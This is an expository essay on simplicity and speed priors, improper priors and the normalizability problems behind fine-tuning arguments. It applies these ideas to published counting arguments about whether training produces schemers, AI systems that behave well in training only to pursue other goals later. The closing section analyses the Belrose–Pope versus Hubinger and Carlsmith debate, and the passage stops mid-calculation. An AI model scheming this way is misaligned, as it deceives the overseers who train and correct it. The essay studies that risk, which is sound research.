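Schmidhuber's speed prior reduces a program's weight the longer it runs, instead of imposing a sharp limit. It is defined using an algorithm called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, FAST runs every program of length l ≤ i bits for 2^(i−l) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Each phase has half the weight of the one before. In every phase in which a program finishes, it contributes its usual 1/2ˡ multiplied by the weight of that phase.

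Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that this amounts, up to a constant factor, to giving a program of l bits that takes t steps a weight of 1/(2²ˡ × t). They propose a variant with the weight 1/(2ˡ × t), which doesn't double the penalty for length. The difference can reverse a comparison. Let goal A have a 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps, and goal B a 15-bit program that takes 16:

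| Weight of a program | Weight of A ÷ weight of B |
|---|---|
| 1/2ˡ | 32 |
| 1/(2²ˡ × t), Schmidhuber | 16 |
| 1/(2ˡ × t), Filan and colleagues | 0.5 |

Both speed priors are computable, because an algorithm can bound how much the unfinished programs might still add to a string's weight. Under Schmidhuber's prior, they can add at most 1/2ᵏ after k phases of FAST. Twenty phases take about 40 million steps, after which the unfinished programs could add less than a millionth. If two strings had confirmed weights of 0.10 and 0.20 at that point, their ratio would be 0.5 to four decimal places.

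For the variant, the bound on the remainder is 2/(k + 1), so the same accuracy takes about two million phases, and each phase takes more than twice as many steps as the one before. In general, computing Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time in the length of the string, and computing the variant takes doubly exponential time. These are upper bounds, but Filan and colleagues also prove that neither prior can be computed in polynomial time. As in the proof about M, they construct a sequence that the predictor gets wrong. Their variant makes few errors on any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute it.

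Speed priors are still semimeasures, and for endless sequences they lose more weight than M does. Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so under the variant all strings of 1,000 bits together weigh at most 1/1,000, and the total shrinks to zero as n grows. Deleting the programs that stop therefore leaves no weight to normalize. Solomonoff normalization still works, and it is now computable because it only divides one computable number by another, but it can still change the ratios between goals.

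### Which goals a time penalty favours

Schmidhuber proposed the 1/t penalty when asking which universe we are likely to live in if a programmer with limited resources is computing it. In a lecture published as Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he adds that most data on a personal computer take microseconds to compute, while very few files take days. This reasoning does not concern training, so someone who applies the penalty to goals needs a separate reason, such as a training process that penalizes computation.

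With such a penalty, a goal counts as simple only if it is also quick to apply. On one of the machines in the earlier CoinRun example, "reach the coin" took 4 bits and "move right" took 9, which made the coin goal 32 times as heavy. Finding a coin takes more work than moving right, and if it took 64 times as many steps, the 1/t penalty would make the coin goal half as heavy as "move right".

The comparison can also depend on how many situations the goals rate. Suppose A has a single 10-bit program that takes n² steps to rate n situations, and B has a single 30-bit program that takes n steps. Under the variant, A has 2²⁰/n times the weight of B. A is about a thousand times as heavy when n is a thousand, but B is heavier once n passes about a million. Filan and colleagues prove a related result for programs that all print the same sequence. If one of them prints the first n bits within f(n)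 steps, the share of the weight held by programs that take much longer tends to zero as n grows.

A time penalty also makes the choice of machine more important. Under M, changing the machine multiplies a string's weight by a factor within fixed limits. Filan and colleagues assume only that a universal machine can simulate others with a polynomial slowdown. If a computation of t steps takes t² steps on a new machine, the penalty changes from 1/t to 1/t². The two penalties differ by a factor of t, which can be arbitrarily large.

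Some safety researchers hope that a speed prior would discourage deception, because a deceptive system has to work out how to play along with its training as well as how to do the task. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews this idea and raises an objection. The fastest way to handle many different tasks may be to search for a program to solve each one, and the fastest search may end up choosing simple programs. A preference for speed could then bring back the preference for simplicity that it was supposed to replace.

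According to the review, running time also cannot serve as a prior on its own, whether measured as the average or maximum number of steps. A program can contain any number of instructions that it never reaches, so infinitely many programs can take the same 100 steps. If each weighs 1/100, the total is infinite. Keeping the total finite still requires a penalty for program length or for the number of components in a circuit.

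## Working with a prior whose total is infinite

Statisticians call a weighting with an infinite total an improper prior. They often use one on purpose, for example by giving every stretch of the number line a weight equal to its length to avoid favouring any value. No rescaling turns these weights into probabilities, but many calculations with them still give sensible answers. Similarly, some ratios between classes of goals are still well defined, while others have no value until someone chooses how to take the limit.

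### Why equal weights never add up to 1

The goals on an infinite list cannot all have the same probability, even if there seems to be no reason to prefer one to another. As with the reward functions that fit a single policy, equal probabilities would add up to 0 if each were 0, and to infinity if each were any larger. Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, gives the same argument for a quantity that could be any positive number. The intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on would need equal probabilities, and there are infinitely many of them.

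Giving every goal the same infinitesimal probability, a number above zero but smaller than every ordinary fraction, cannot make the total 1 if infinite sums still follow the usual rules. Pruss credits the argument to the philosopher Timothy McGrew. If each goal has probability i, the total is i + i + i + …. Grouping the same goals in pairs gives 2i + 2i + 2i + …, which is twice the first sum. The total would have to equal its own double, so it could not be 1.

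### Which ratios have a value

Without probabilities, it is still possible to compare weights. If every goal weighs 1, a class of six goals is three times as heavy as a class of two. What happens with larger classes depends on whether their weights are finite:

| Weight of S | Weight of N | Ratio of S to N |
|---|---|---|
| finite | finite and above 0 | weight of S ÷ weight of N |
| finite | infinite | 0 |
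| infinite | infinite | undefined until someone chooses a limit |

A cutoff makes these rules concrete by keeping a finite part of the list, which then grows so that every goal is eventually included. When both classes have finite weight, every cutoff leads to the same final ratio. If S has six goals and N has infinitely many, the ratio of S to N is 0.006 when the cutoff includes a thousand goals from N and 0.000006 when it includes a million, so it tends to 0 however the list grows. When both weights are infinite, the result depends on how fast the cutoff adds goals from each class.

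Matching the members of two infinite classes does not show which class is more probable. Suppose S contains the goals A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and N contains B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on. Matching A₁ with B₁ and B₂, A₂ with B₃ and B₄, and so on gives each goal in S two goals in N, with none left over. But matching B₁ with A₁ and A₂, B₂ with A₃ and A₄, and so on gives each goal in N two goals in S. The translation argument from the previous section fails for the same reason. It can show that N has at least 1/32 as much weight as S, but when S has infinite weight, this implies only that N does too.

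### The order of the list

Suppose the A-goals are "collect 1 coin", "collect 2 coins" and so on, the B-goals are "touch 1 wall", "touch 2 walls" and so on, and each goal has a weight of 1. Listing them as A, B, A, B, … puts 150 goals of each kind among the first 300, a ratio of 1:1. Listing them as A, B, B, A, B, B, … puts 100 A-goals and 200 B-goals among the first 300, a ratio of 1:2. Both lists contain every goal exactly once, and each ratio stays the same as its list continues. A list with nine B-goals after each A-goal would give a ratio of 1:9.

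Cosmologists have the same problem. In some theories, the universe endlessly produces new "pocket" universes, so anything that can happen happens infinitely often. *Eternal inflation and its implications* points out that the fraction of pocket universes with a given property is then infinity divided by infinity. In the paper's example, half of the whole numbers are odd in the usual order, but two thirds are odd if the list puts two odd numbers before each even one. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) describes a rule that takes the numbers in sequence and finds the limit of the fraction that are odd. The rule gives a single answer for each ordering, but that answer depends on the ordering.

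Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2019) give a more lopsided cutoff in *Improper vs finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities*. At stage n, it includes the even numbers from 0 to 2n² and the odd numbers from 1 to 2n + 1. At stage 100, there are 10,001 even numbers and 101 odd ones, so 99% are even. The even share tends to 100% as n grows, although every odd number is eventually included.

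### Cutoffs for plain description length

Plain description length, which gives every n-bit string a weight of 1/2ⁿ, also produces weights with an infinite total. Length seems to offer a natural order for adding them. Suppose that S contains the goals whose descriptions begin with 1 and N contains those whose descriptions begin with 01. At each length from two bits up, half of the strings begin with 1 and a quarter begin with 01. A cutoff at 100 bits therefore gives S a weight of 50 and N a weight of 24.75, since N has no one-bit string. The ratio of S's weight to N's tends to 2 as the cutoff rises.

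A limit on running time is another reasonable cutoff, and it may favour a different class. Suppose that programs beginning with 01 take one step for each bit of their length. The result then depends on how long the programs beginning with 1 take:

| Cutoff | Weight of S | Weight of N | Ratio in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 50 | 24.75 | 2 |
| 200 steps, if an n-bit program in S takes 2n | 50 | 49.75 | 1 |
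| 10,000 steps, if an n-bit program in S takes n² | 50 | 2,499.75 | 0 |

In every row, each string has the same weight of 1/2ⁿ, and the cutoff eventually includes all of them.

The steeper penalty 1/2^((1+e)n), which has a finite total for any e above 0, makes S heavier than N by a factor of 2 × 2^e. This factor is 4 for e = 1 and about 2.14 for e = 0.1, and it tends to 2 as e approaches 0. The 100-bit cutoff also gives 2, which is some support for that answer, but both methods give all strings of the same length the same weight. Someone who prefers 2 to the other answers needs a reason to think that length is what matters in training.

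### When data make the total finite

Evidence can turn an improper prior into a probability distribution. Updating multiplies each goal's weight by the probability of the observed behaviour under that goal. Suppose that goals 1, 2, 3 and so on each have weight 1, and that goal k gives the observed behaviour a probability of 1/2ᵏ. The new weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution even though the original weights had an infinite total.

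Updating on a behaviour leaves the total infinite if infinitely many goals of weight 1 each give that behaviour a probability of at least 1/1,000. The total can stay infinite even when evidence rules out most goals. Under plain description length, evidence that fixed the first 50 bits of a goal's description would rule out all but one in 2⁵⁰ of the longer strings. The remaining strings of each length would together weigh 1/2⁵⁰, and there are infinitely many lengths, so the total would still be infinite.

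If infinitely many goals in S and in N fit the training data equally well, updating on the data multiplies all their weights by the same number, so both totals remain infinite.

### Inferring rewards from choices

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) infer an agent's reward function from its actions. Their method starts with a prior on reward functions and assumes that the agent is more likely to choose an action when it can expect more total reward afterwards. They suggest a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax for someone with no idea what the rewards are. They say someone who doesn't want to specify Rmax can try the improper prior that gives every reward function a weight of 1.

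The simplest case shows what can go wrong. An agent repeatedly chooses between actions a and b, with rewards r_a and r_b, and follows the logistic rule

probability of choosing a = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b)))

The choices depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same number to both doesn't change how well they fit the choices. Under a flat prior on both rewards, the pairs with any given difference form an infinitely long line and all fit equally well, so the total weight stays infinite after any number of choices.

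Fixing r_b at 0 removes the duplicates. Suppose that the agent chooses a in k out of n trials. Writing p for the probability of choosing a, the total weight is

∫ pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dr_a = ∫ pᵏ⁻¹ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ dp = B(k, n − k)

where the second integral runs from 0 to 1. The powers fall by one because a small change in r_a changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. B is the Beta function, which is finite only if both of its arguments are above zero, so the agent must have chosen each action at least once.

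If the agent chooses a 9 times out of 10, the weights total B(9, 1) = 1/9. Dividing them by 1/9 gives a proper distribution, in which r_a is above 0 with probability 1 − (1/2)⁹, or 511/512. The agent is therefore 511 times as likely to prefer a as to prefer b.

If the agent chooses a all 10 times, the total is infinite. Every very large reward predicts the choices almost perfectly, so the weight of rewards above a million is infinite while the weight below a million is finite. By the rule for finite and infinite weights, the reward must be above a million. A single choice of a would be enough to reach the same absurd conclusion. Restoring the limits on rewards avoids this but makes the estimate depend on the limits. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the average reward as an estimate, which comes out as follows:

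| Allowed rewards for a | Estimate after 9 out of 10 | Estimate after 10 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| −100 to 100 | 2.7 | 51 |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 2.7 | 501 |

The algorithm does not detect when the total is infinite. It moves from one reward function to another using only the ratio between their weights at each step, which Ramachandran and Amir present as an advantage because the total is hard to compute. With an infinite total, each step would still work, but the averages would never settle. Ramachandran and Amir's proof that the algorithm converges quickly assumes limits on the rewards.

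With three actions and one reward fixed at 0, the training data can make the total finite only if the agent chose each action at least once. The data cannot do this if a flat prior covers the reward for a situation that never affected behaviour in training. This seriously limits attempts to predict a system's goals, since competing predictions often differ only about such situations.

### Rényi's conditional probabilities

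Some statisticians have tried to put improper priors on a firm footing instead of avoiding them. Taraldsen (2019), in *Conditional probability in Rényi spaces*, traces one approach to a theory that Alfréd Rényi published in 1955 to make room for infinite totals. Its basic quantity is the probability of one thing given another:

P(A given B) = (weight of A and B together) / (weight of B)

where the weight of B must be finite and above zero. If every goal weighs 1 and B contains two coin goals and one wall goal, the probability of a coin goal given B is 2/3. Multiplying all weights by the same constant changes nothing, so the theory gives a formal basis for ratio arguments between finite classes. The price is that a coin goal has no probability in its own right, or given any class of infinite weight. The theory therefore doesn't choose between 1:1 and 1:2 for the two endless classes of goals.

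*On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) instead keeps Kolmogorov's axioms but lets the total be infinite. It allows updating on an observed quantity if the quantity is sigma-finite, meaning that its possible values can be split into a list of groups that each have finite weight. The choice experiment fails this test because "ten out of ten" is a single outcome with infinite weight and cannot be split further.

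In *Statistics with improper posteriors*, Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2018) allow the total to stay infinite even after updating. Under their approach, someone who had seen ten choices of a could say that a reward between 20 and 40 was about twice as probable as one between 10 and 20, but not how probable either was. That person would also have no usable estimate of the reward.

### The marginalization paradox

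The statistician Dennis Lindley based a 1965 textbook on Rényi's theory. According to *Improper posteriors are not improper* (Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist, 2017), he retracted the idea in 1973. He did so because of a set of paradoxes published by Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek, in which two calculations from the same improper prior both look correct but disagree. *The marginalization paradox and the formal Bayes' law* (2007) stresses that these paradoxes arise in ordinary statistical problems.

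Suppose an agent picks up coins and keys at random moments. It picks up keys at a rate of φ per minute and coins at a rate of θφ, so θ measures how much it favours coins and φ measures how busy it is. To compare θ = 1 with θ = 3, Ann and Bob give the two values equal prior weight and use a flat improper prior for φ.

Ann knows how long the agent took to find its first coin, x, and its first key, y. She sums over all values of φ and finds that the weight of θ is proportional to θ/(θ + z)³, where z = y/x. Bob knows only z, whose distribution does not depend on how busy the agent is. He finds from this distribution that the weight of θ is proportional to θ/(θ + z)².

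If both waits are equally long, z is 1. Ann gets weights of 1/8 for θ = 1 and 3/64 for θ = 3, so she considers the first value 2.7 times as probable. Bob gets 1/4 and 3/16, a ratio of 1.3, even though Ann's formula uses x and y only through z, which Bob also knows. Bob cannot reach Ann's answer by choosing different prior weights for θ, because that would multiply his ratio by the same factor for every z, and he would need a factor of 2 when z is 1 but 1.2 when z is 9.

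Even a single value of θ has infinite prior weight here, because it comes with every possible φ. Putting a cap on φ shows why Ann and Bob disagree. Under any finite cap, Bob's ratio is exactly right for someone who knows only z, while Ann's formula is a good approximation only when the waits are long enough for the cap not to matter. But if φ is equally likely to be anything up to the cap, raising the cap makes the agent busier and the waits shorter, so the cap still matters however high it is. The two formulas agree if φ instead has a weight proportional to 1/φ, which also has an infinite total.

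Taraldsen and colleagues argue that the conflict is only apparent and that Rényi's theory can serve as a basis for statistics. The sigma-finite condition shows how such a defence can work. With a flat prior on φ, every range of z has infinite weight, so the theory allows Ann to update on x and y but does not allow Bob to update on z alone. This removes the contradiction, but it is less helpful as advice, because following it means using Ann's 2.7 instead of the 1.3 that Bob would get under any finite cap.

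### Limits of proper priors

Another defence is that an improper prior is shorthand for a sequence of proper ones. *Approximation of improper priors* (2013) shows that every improper prior is the limit of some such sequence, and that each sequence has at most one improper limit, apart from a constant factor. In the choice experiment, the estimate of 2.7 after 9 out of 10 is a limit of this kind, since widening the allowed range barely changes it.

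Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, explain why this is not enough. For any fixed observation, cutting off an improper prior at ever wider limits gives conclusions that approach those of the improper prior, provided that the improper prior has a finite total once multiplied by the likelihood. This holds even for priors that lead to systematic errors. In Stone's "Flatland" example, the probability of an event given the data is higher than its frequency for all data and all true parameter values.

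Bit strings provide a small example of the same kind. A machine starts with an unknown string and deletes its last bit, adds a 0 or adds a 1, each with probability 1/3. Suppose the result is 0110. The machine either added a 0 to 011 or deleted the last bit of 01100 or 01101. If all starting strings have equal weight, the probability of deletion is 2/3, as it is for every result with at least one bit. But the machine deletes a bit only a third of the time, whatever string it starts with, so anyone who bet on deletion at even odds would usually lose.

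A proper prior cannot have this effect. Suppose all strings of up to n bits have equal weight, so that about half of them have the full n bits. About half of the time, the result has n or n + 1 bits, and the machine cannot have reached it by deleting a bit because no string on the list is long enough. The rest of the time, the probability of deletion is 2/3, so the average is the correct 1/3. The cutoff affects about half of the results however large n is. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* reports a similar argument in cosmology, that a cutoff in time does not disappear in the limit because a fixed share of observers always reach it.

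An infinite total does not always cause this problem. If each n-bit string has weight 1/2ⁿ, then 011 has weight 1/8, 01100 and 01101 have weight 1/32 each, and deletion has the correct probability of 1/3.

Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié therefore consider a stricter test, which averages the error over the data that each proper prior predicts. They prove that an improper prior with an inconsistency like Flatland's fails this test for every sequence of proper priors, but priors with milder inconsistencies can pass. They also give examples that pass with one sequence of cutoffs and fail with another, contrary to an earlier conjecture.

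Even when the data are informative, comparing a single goal with an infinite class can depend on the cutoff. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié discuss a prior that puts a fixed probability on the value 0 and spreads the rest ever more widely. Suppose that N contains one goal, which gives some object a reward of exactly 0, while S contains goals that give it other rewards. Each class starts with a probability of 1/2, and the rewards in S follow a bell curve around 0. A measurement with a typical error of 1 puts the reward at 3. The probability of N after the measurement is 10% if rewards in S have a typical size of 10, 53% if it is 100, and 92% if it is 1,000. As the typical size grows without limit, the probability of N approaches 100% whatever the measurement.

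Barnes (2017), in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, explains that an improper prior can be tolerable for estimating a quantity within one theory, because the arbitrary constant in its weights cancels, but that the constant does not cancel when the theory is compared with another. Comparing classes of goals can resemble either task. The constant cancels if one weighting covers both classes and the data leave finite totals, but not if each class has its own prior.

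### Finitely additive probability

The opposite compromise is to keep the total at 1 and give up the rule for infinite sums. In finitely additive probability, which the statistician Bruno de Finetti championed, the probabilities of exclusive possibilities must add up only when there are finitely many of them. Every goal on an infinite list can then have probability 0 while the whole list has probability 1.

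Pruss defends requiring probabilities to add up only over finitely many possibilities. Someone who breaks this rule will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which is a strong reason to keep it. Pruss finds no comparable reason to extend the rule to infinitely many possibilities. The extended rule already fails for uncountable sets, since a number chosen evenly between 0 and 1 has probability 0 of taking any particular value, even though it is certain to take one.

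However, a finitely additive probability does not by itself determine the ratio between infinite classes. As Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié note, the even numbers get probability 1/2 from the usual cutoffs and 1 from the lopsided one. Their probability must be 1/2 if we require that a set keep its probability when we add the same number to every member. That requirement is reasonable for whole numbers, but goals have no obvious "next" goal to move to.

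Fixing the order does not always produce a ratio either. If all strings have equal weight, the ratio of goals with odd-length descriptions to goals with even-length descriptions never settles as the length cutoff rises. Strings of the longest allowed length outnumber all shorter strings combined, so the ratio is about 2 when the cutoff is odd and about 1/2 when it is even. *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* (2014) adds a condition on finitely additive probabilities that determines the answer for some sets like this, but one then has to justify the condition.

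Giving up infinite sums also leads to strange conditional judgments. Suppose two systems each get a goal from the same infinite numbered list, independently and with no number favoured. If the first system has goal number 1,000,000, the second almost certainly has a higher number, because only a million goals have that number or a lower one. The same reasoning works for any other number, and it works equally well starting from the second system's number. Someone who learned only one system's number would therefore be sure that the other system's was higher, whichever system they learned about.

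Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié prove that improper priors and finitely additive probabilities describe different features of a sequence of proper priors. The improper limit gives the relative weights of individual goals, and the finitely additive limit describes where the probability goes as it moves towards infinity. For example, the nth prior could divide a probability of 1/n equally among the first n goals and give the rest to a single B-goal further down the list. Any two goals would eventually have equal weights, yet the total probability of the B-goals would tend to 1. The ratios between individual goals therefore don't determine the ratio between two infinite classes of goals.

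### The normalizability objection to fine-tuning arguments

Philosophers have debated a similar problem in the fine-tuning argument, which starts from the claim that life could exist only if certain physical constants fell within narrow ranges. Its supporters conclude that a life-permitting universe was improbable and needs an explanation, such as a designer or many universes. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, object that a narrow range doesn't establish a low probability. If a constant could have had any value and ranges of equal width are equally likely, the total probability is infinite or zero instead of one.

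Pruss illustrates the problem with a hypothetical constant that permits life only between 8.0 and 20.2. If the constant had to lie between 0 and a million, this range would have a probability of 0.0000122. If it could be any positive number, the limiting probability would be 0 for this range and also for the range from 0.0000000001 to 10,000,000,000. The wider range still has about 820 million times the weight, because the ratio of two finite weights is defined even when the total is infinite. But since both probabilities are 0, an argument that treats a low probability as evidence of design would work equally well for an enormous life-permitting range, which critics of the argument consider absurd.

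Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, ask whether the argument could avoid exact probabilities, as a ratio argument does. Its supporters would claim only that, given life, a designer is more probable than no designer. By Bayes' rule, the comparison is between

P(life given a designer) × P(designer) and P(life given no designer) × P(no designer)

Colyvan and colleagues reply that this derivation requires the overall probability of life to be above zero, but the standard calculation makes it exactly zero. An inequality does not help if it compares shares of an infinite total. For goals, "S is more likely than N" is no safer than "S has probability 0.9" if S and N each have infinite weight.

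Pruss replies by accepting the argument from the wide range too. Suppose a bomb will go off somewhere in an infinite universe, with no place favoured, and you are offered a bet in which you win $1 if it goes off more than a thousand miles from Earth and lose $100 otherwise. If you learned that the blast would be within 10¹⁰⁰ miles, the bet would be excellent, and if you learned that it would be further away, you would be certain to win. You should therefore accept the bet without knowing which is true. This supports treating a finite weight as negligible next to an infinite one, but it doesn't help compare two infinite regions. The example of the numbered goals also gives a reason not to extend the reasoning to infinitely many cases.

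Most other replies replace the flat prior. Barnes argues that current theories of physics break down beyond certain energies, which limits some constants to finite ranges, and that physicists have reasons to expect others to be close to 1. Colyvan and colleagues object to finite ranges on the grounds that a range wide enough to make life improbable, but not so wide that the probability of life vanishes, would itself need fine-tuning. *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* (2021) accepts the objection to uniform priors but notes that an infinitely long range can have a small probability under a proper prior. For example, the standard bell curve gives almost no probability to the entire range below minus a billion. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, also proposes a solution within ordinary probability theory, which depends on choosing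 a suitable distribution.

Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, finds the objection unconvincing overall, partly because physics can justify limits and partly because some theories of infinitesimal probability avoid the problem. Because of McGrew's argument about pairs, those theories have to change the usual rules for infinite sums. For goals, a limit on description length could serve the same purpose as Barnes's physical limits, but if both classes of goals continue up to the limit, the ratio between them may depend on where the limit is and what it measures.

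Even ratios between finite ranges depend on how the constant is expressed, a problem Pruss admits being unable to solve. Suppose a law contains a positive constant K. The same law can be written using C = e^(−K), which lies between 0 and 1. If equal ranges of K get equal weight, values of K from 8.0 to 20.2 get about 1.5 times as much weight as values from 0 to 8.0. If equal ranges of C get equal weight, they get only about 1/3,000 as much. The second prior has a finite total and can easily be normalized, but that does not make it the right one. Pruss suggests that the simpler form of the law might be preferable, but using that rule would require a measure of simplicity for laws. A flat prior on rewards or on a network's parameters requires the same choice, since rewriting those numbers can change which ranges count as equal.

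## Applying the checks to a published argument about deceptive goals

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack arguments that training is likely to produce schemers. A schemer is a system that behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal, which it would pursue given the chance. Evan Hubinger, whose talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* makes a similar case for deceptive goals, replied in the comments with a ratio argument about infinite bit strings that is specific enough to test with numbers.

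### The overfitting parody

The essay's main target is an argument that Carlsmith sets out in *Scheming AIs*. According to the argument, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but almost any long-term goal could give a schemer a reason to earn it. In that sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

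Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to overfitting, which means memorizing the training examples and failing on new ones. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything with new inputs. There are more ways to overfit, so by this reasoning, training should produce a network that overfits.

The paper's example is a network that learns to add two numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the training data covered 992 problems. A function that fits those 992 can give any answer to each of the other 99,999,008, so the number of functions that fit is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. Networks trained on this task do generalize to new problems, but if all these functions were equally probable, the network would get only about one new problem in 20,000 right.

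Networks generalize even though they are able to overfit. The essay cites an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on other data. Networks of the same kind that were trained normally got 98.5% of new examples right.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how someone divides the possibilities. A die has six faces, but if every orientation were equally probable, dice would often come to rest on a corner. Dividing the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a probability of one half. Without the principle, they see very little reason to expect scheming, and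 they put the probability that it arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

A later post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. A random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle with probability 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method spreads probability evenly over a different set of options, so "random chord" has no definite meaning until we say how the chord is picked. The post still treats counting arguments as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how developers actually train systems.

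The parody shows that equal weights on functions are a terrible guide to what networks learn, but not that every other weighting fails. In the comments, Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob ate in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, where "Chinese" is a reasonable guess. If we learn that Bob once chose golf in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, we know more about his leisure preferences but not much more about where he ate. Carlsmith adds that whatever stops networks from overfitting might favour schemers too. A common candidate is a preference for simplicity, which would bring back the simplicity argument.

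### Hubinger's count of infinite strings

Hubinger agrees that counting functions does not work. The alternative is to count the infinite strings of bits that a machine could read as its program.

One program needs 10 bits and then stops reading. Another needs 20 bits for its core logic and then reads 15 more bits that can be anything. Counting behaviours strongly favours the second program, which has 2¹⁵ (32,768) variants. But among strings of 35 bits, 2²⁵ begin with the first program and only 2¹⁵ begin with the second program's core logic, so the first has 1,024 times the weight. This is because the 25 bits that the first program never reads can take any value, just like the 15 bits that select a variant of the second.

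The overfitting parody therefore fails. A table of 992 arbitrary answers takes about 14,200 bits to store, since each answer is one of 19,999. If a program for addition takes 200 bits, its weight is 1/2²⁰⁰, while all the programs that begin with such a table have a combined weight of at most about 1/2¹⁴²⁰⁰, no matter how many different ways they answer the other problems.

Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. In their parody, a preference for simplicity should favour an overfitting network, because it could do something very simple outside its training data, such as always answering 0. Carlsmith replies that fitting the training data and then switching to a different function does not seem simple. Counting bits supports this reply, because a program that adds on the training problems and answers 0 elsewhere still needs the instructions for addition, plus a test for when to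 use them. If the test takes at least 20 bits, programs built this way have at most a millionth of the weight of plain addition.

The same penalty need not apply to a schemer, which behaves well in training and badly later, because a schemer need not contain a switch of this kind. Carlsmith points out that it pursues the same goal in both situations, and the change in behaviour follows from the goal and the circumstances. Hubinger goes further and argues that deception is likely because it is a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of training data, rather than a case of overfitting.

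As in the talk, Hubinger assumes that the bits for a system's world model and search procedure cancel, which leaves only its objective. There are three quantities:

- a is the number of bits in the simplest aligned objective.
- l is the minimum number of bits needed for any long-term objective.
- b is the number of further bits needed to specify one particular long-term objective.

Hubinger grants for the sake of argument that a is less than l + b, so the simplest aligned objective is simpler than the simplest deceptive one. However, l alone is less than a. Every infinite string that begins with the a bits counts as aligned, and every one that begins with the l bits counts as deceptive. The aligned class therefore has weight 1/2ᵃ, and the deceptive class has the larger weight 1/2ˡ. The machine must read l + b bits to have a complete deceptive program, but Hubinger counts only the first l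 because nothing constrains the rest.

### The quarrel over indifference

Hubinger called this count a form of indifference between infinite strings. Belrose objected that no normalized probability measure can give every infinite string the same probability. According to Belrose, Hubinger was really using a weighting that favours short programs, which builds in substantive assumptions about what is likely. Hubinger answered that the derivation's only assumption is that each new bit the machine reads is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows from this. Belrose replied that the preference comes from requiring programs to halt, so "indifference" is still the wrong word, but acknowledged that this might be a dispute about terminology.

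Hubinger is right that the measure exists. Fair coin flips give probability 1/2 to the strings that begin with 0, 1/4 to those that begin with 01, and 1 to all infinite strings together. Each single infinite string has probability zero, since they cannot all have the same probability above zero. The indifference consists in giving 0 and 1 equal probability at each step, rather than in giving all whole strings equal probability, because a coin that lands on 0 two thirds of the time also gives every single string probability zero.

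The preference for short programs comes from how the machine reads its input. If it stops reading after a 10-bit program, it behaves the same way on every string that begins with those 10 bits, and these strings make up 1/1,024 of the total. The program doesn't have to halt, since one that reads 10 bits and then prints forever has the same weight. Belrose's explanation is therefore slightly wrong.

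Belrose is right that coin flips have no bearing on goals until a machine gives the strings a meaning, and this is the more important point about goals. The same fair coin can make one objective more probable on one machine and a competing objective more probable on another. Hubinger says that indifference between infinite strings does not let people divide up the possibilities however they like. That is true of strings, but people still divide up the goals when they choose a machine.

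Hubinger acknowledges that the choice of machine is open, and suggests looking for one whose prior generalizes well, since networks do. This requirement is sensible but may not narrow the choice enough, because two machines could both make addition far simpler than a table of answers and still differ in which objectives they make simple.

The same disagreement came up in the comments on *counting arguments in ai safety*. One commenter imagined giving the theoretical agent AIXI a random value function, drawn from bit strings weighted by length, and offered odds of 999,999 to 1 against the agent having the goal of building anime cat-girls. The author suspected that no single encoding of value functions is privileged, which would leave the probability undefined, though some encodings look stranger than others. The commenter would probably win the bet, because on any machine at most a million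 goals can have a probability of one in a million or more. That reasoning doesn't help compare two broad classes of goals.

### How many continuations give a working goal

Hubinger's argument moves from "the remaining bits are not pinned down" to "every string with this beginning is deceptive". No one in the exchange puts numbers on this step, but it is easy to test. Let h be the probability that random bits, read after the first l, complete a working long-term objective. The deceptive class then weighs h/2ˡ, and

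deceptive weight ÷ aligned weight = h × 2^(a − l)

If a = 20, l = 12 and b = 14, both of Hubinger's conditions hold, since 20 < 12 + 14 and 12 < 20. The aligned objective has weight 1/2²⁰. The deceptive class has weight at most 1/2¹², which it reaches if every continuation works, and at least 1/2²⁶, because one particular objective is complete after 14 more bits.

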